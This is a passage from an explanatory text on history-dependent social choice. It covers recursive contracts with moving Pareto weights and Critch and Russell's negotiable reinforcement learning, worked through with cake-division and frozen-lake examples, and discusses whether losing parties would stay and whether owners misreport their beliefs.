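A planner can keep the same record as weights. In *Recursive Contracts*, Marcet and Marimon (2019) study problems in which promises about the future limit what a planner can do now, so the ordinary Bellman equation fails. They restore a similar equation by adding a variable that summarises earlier commitments and serves as a set of weights in the rest of the problem.

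An earlier version, Marcet and Marimon (2009), applies this to partners who invest together and can leave at any time. The planner starts with a weight $\mu_i$ for each partner and updates it by

$$\mu_{i,t+1}=\mu_{i,t}+\lambda_{i,t}.$$

Here $\lambda_{i,t}$ is the Lagrange multiplier on partner $i$'s willingness to stay, which measures how much welfare the planner would gain if that partner were slightly easier to keep. It is zero unless the partner would otherwise leave. The planner then divides consumption so that

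$$\frac{u'(c_{i,t})}{u'(c_{j,t})}=\frac{\mu_{j,t+1}}{\mu_{i,t+1}} ,$$

where $u'$ is the utility from a little more consumption. A partner whose weight rises therefore gets more now and in later periods, which spreads the cost of keeping them over time.

In the weekly example, both weights start at 1. Ana's rises to 1.25 in her first lucky week. When Ben is lucky, his rises to 1.55, which puts him ahead by the same ratio. Weights never fall, but a partner loses influence when someone else's weight rises.

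These updated weights also keep the planner consistent with its own plan. If it recomputes the plan halfway through with the original weights, it may break promises it made to keep someone from leaving, whereas with the updated weights it follows the original plan.

Weights work less well when people's utilities are linear, as in the two-round example. After (4,0), every division of the 4 units ties under equal weights, so the weights can't show that Ben was promised all 4. Marimon and Werner (2021) and *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) extend the method to cases where it doesn't give a unique solution.

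### Compensating the unlucky or paying the lucky

Accumulated rewards, promises and moving weights all make the best action depend on history, but they can push it in opposite directions.

| Record | What it stores | Effect of a lucky week for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated rewards | What each person has received | Ben gets more later |
| Promised utility | What each person is owed from now on | Ana gets more later if she could leave |
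| Moving weights | How much each person counts from now on | Ana gets more later if she could leave |

A fair agent uses its record to compensate whoever has had less, but a planner that can't enforce the agreement uses it to give more to whoever would gain most by leaving, usually the person who has just been lucky. In the two-round example, Ben has the stronger claim to the 4 units after (4,0), but Ana can stop him from getting all of them.

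Ana therefore receives the extra 0.43 units in the weekly example because she would not cooperate without them, not because she deserves them. Ben accepts this because he would be worse off without the arrangement. A designer who can prevent people from leaving, or penalize them for it, can reduce the extra amount. For example, if Ana had to leave a deposit of more than 2 units before the two rounds began, and lost it by reopening the talks, she would gain nothing from reopening them.

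The records also require different information. An agent can add up rewards from what it observes. To know whether a promise is large enough, it has to predict the future and estimate how well each person could do elsewhere. If it underestimates Ana's alternatives, she leaves even though its record of her rewards is correct. An agent that must produce fair totals and keep everyone willing to take part may need both records, since what people have received doesn't determine what it had to promise them.

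### When people disagree about the facts

So far Ana and Ben have agreed about the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what a jointly owned machine should do when its owners disagree about them. He worries that the owners may otherwise build separate machines. A couple could end up with two domestic robots that get in each other's way, and two countries could end up in an arms race that leaves less time for safety.

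Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the problem with a cake that a robot will divide between two people. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ana is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Ana and a green one to Ben, each expects

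$$0.9\times30+0.1\times0=27 .$$

Both therefore prefer a plan that is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Ana's weight is below one third, the robot gives Ben the cake whatever the colour. If her weight is above two thirds, the robot gives the cake to Ana. In between, it splits the cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, one person expects at most 20.

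Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by each person's own beliefs, exactly when the weights change with the evidence. Suppose person $j$ starts with weight $w_j$, and the agent has taken actions $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$ and observed $o_1,\dots,o_t$. Their weight becomes proportional to

$$w_j\,\Pr\nolimits_j(o_1,\dots,o_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) ,$$

where the probability is the one that person $j$ assigned to those observations. The agent then maximises the weighted sum of expected utilities, using each person's own beliefs to calculate their expectation. With equal starting weights, a red cake moves the weights to 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, and the robot gives her the whole cake.

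The proof replaces the two people with a single imaginary problem in which a hidden coin, weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, determines whether the world works as Ana believes and her utility counts, or as Ben believes and his does. The best plan for this problem maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities, as does any Pareto-optimal plan for some choice of weights. As the agent makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the coin, and that belief gives the current weights. If Ana and Ben share the same beliefs, every observation is equally likely under both, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

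The record here is of how well each person predicted what the agent saw, not of their rewards, so someone can lose influence without having received anything.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. The agent moves on a grid with two kinds of goal, one for each owner. The first owner believes that every move succeeds, and the second believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and sending the agent to a neighbouring square.

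In a world where every move succeeded, the agent at first headed for the second owner's goal. Each success multiplied the first owner's relative weight by $1/0.8$, so eight successes in a row raised it about sixfold. The agent then turned towards the first owner's goal. In a slippery world, the first move failed, which the first owner had considered impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

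### Will the loser of the bet stay?

After a red cake, Ben is in much the same position as Ana in round two of the earlier example. He accepted the agreement for good reasons, but from now on it gives him nothing. Critch and Russell note that the bets could make negotiations more successful only if people are still willing to keep the contract after the bets are settled.

Desai and colleagues examined how the losing owner's expectations change. At each point on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations under that owner's beliefs and recorded the average future reward. When every move succeeded, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first owner's expected reward collapsed after the first move. The simulated owners couldn't leave, so the experiment shows when they might want to leave, but not whether the agreement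 would survive.

It is also doubtful that people should want such a bet. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the true probability of red is $p$, the bet gives Ana an average of $30p$ and Ben $30(1-p)$, and these can't both be above 20. So at least one of them is wrong to prefer it. The bet also leaves one of them without cake in every run, so its expected Nash welfare is 0. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* objected that people often prefer a fair division to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely.

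Owners can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs, although another reviewer suggested that they have a reason to be honest, since good predictions earn them weight. In the cake example, suppose Ben reports honestly, but Ana claims that red and green are equally likely. After a red cake, her weight is 83%, and she still gets the whole cake. After a green one, her weight is 36% instead of 10%, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 instead of 27. Critch and his colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone already knows what the others believe.

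An agreement can limit the stakes so that the loser has a reason to stay. Suppose either person could get a utility of 5 elsewhere and has to decide whether to leave after seeing the colour. The robot can then promise the loser a one-in-four chance of half the cake, which is worth 5, and the winner still expects 27.5. Before seeing the cake, each person expects

$$0.9\times27.5+0.1\times5=25.25 .$$

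In general, if leaving is worth $k$, each expects $27-0.35k$. The more leaving is worth, the less they can bet on their disagreement, and at $k=20$ they can only agree to split the cake whatever its colour.
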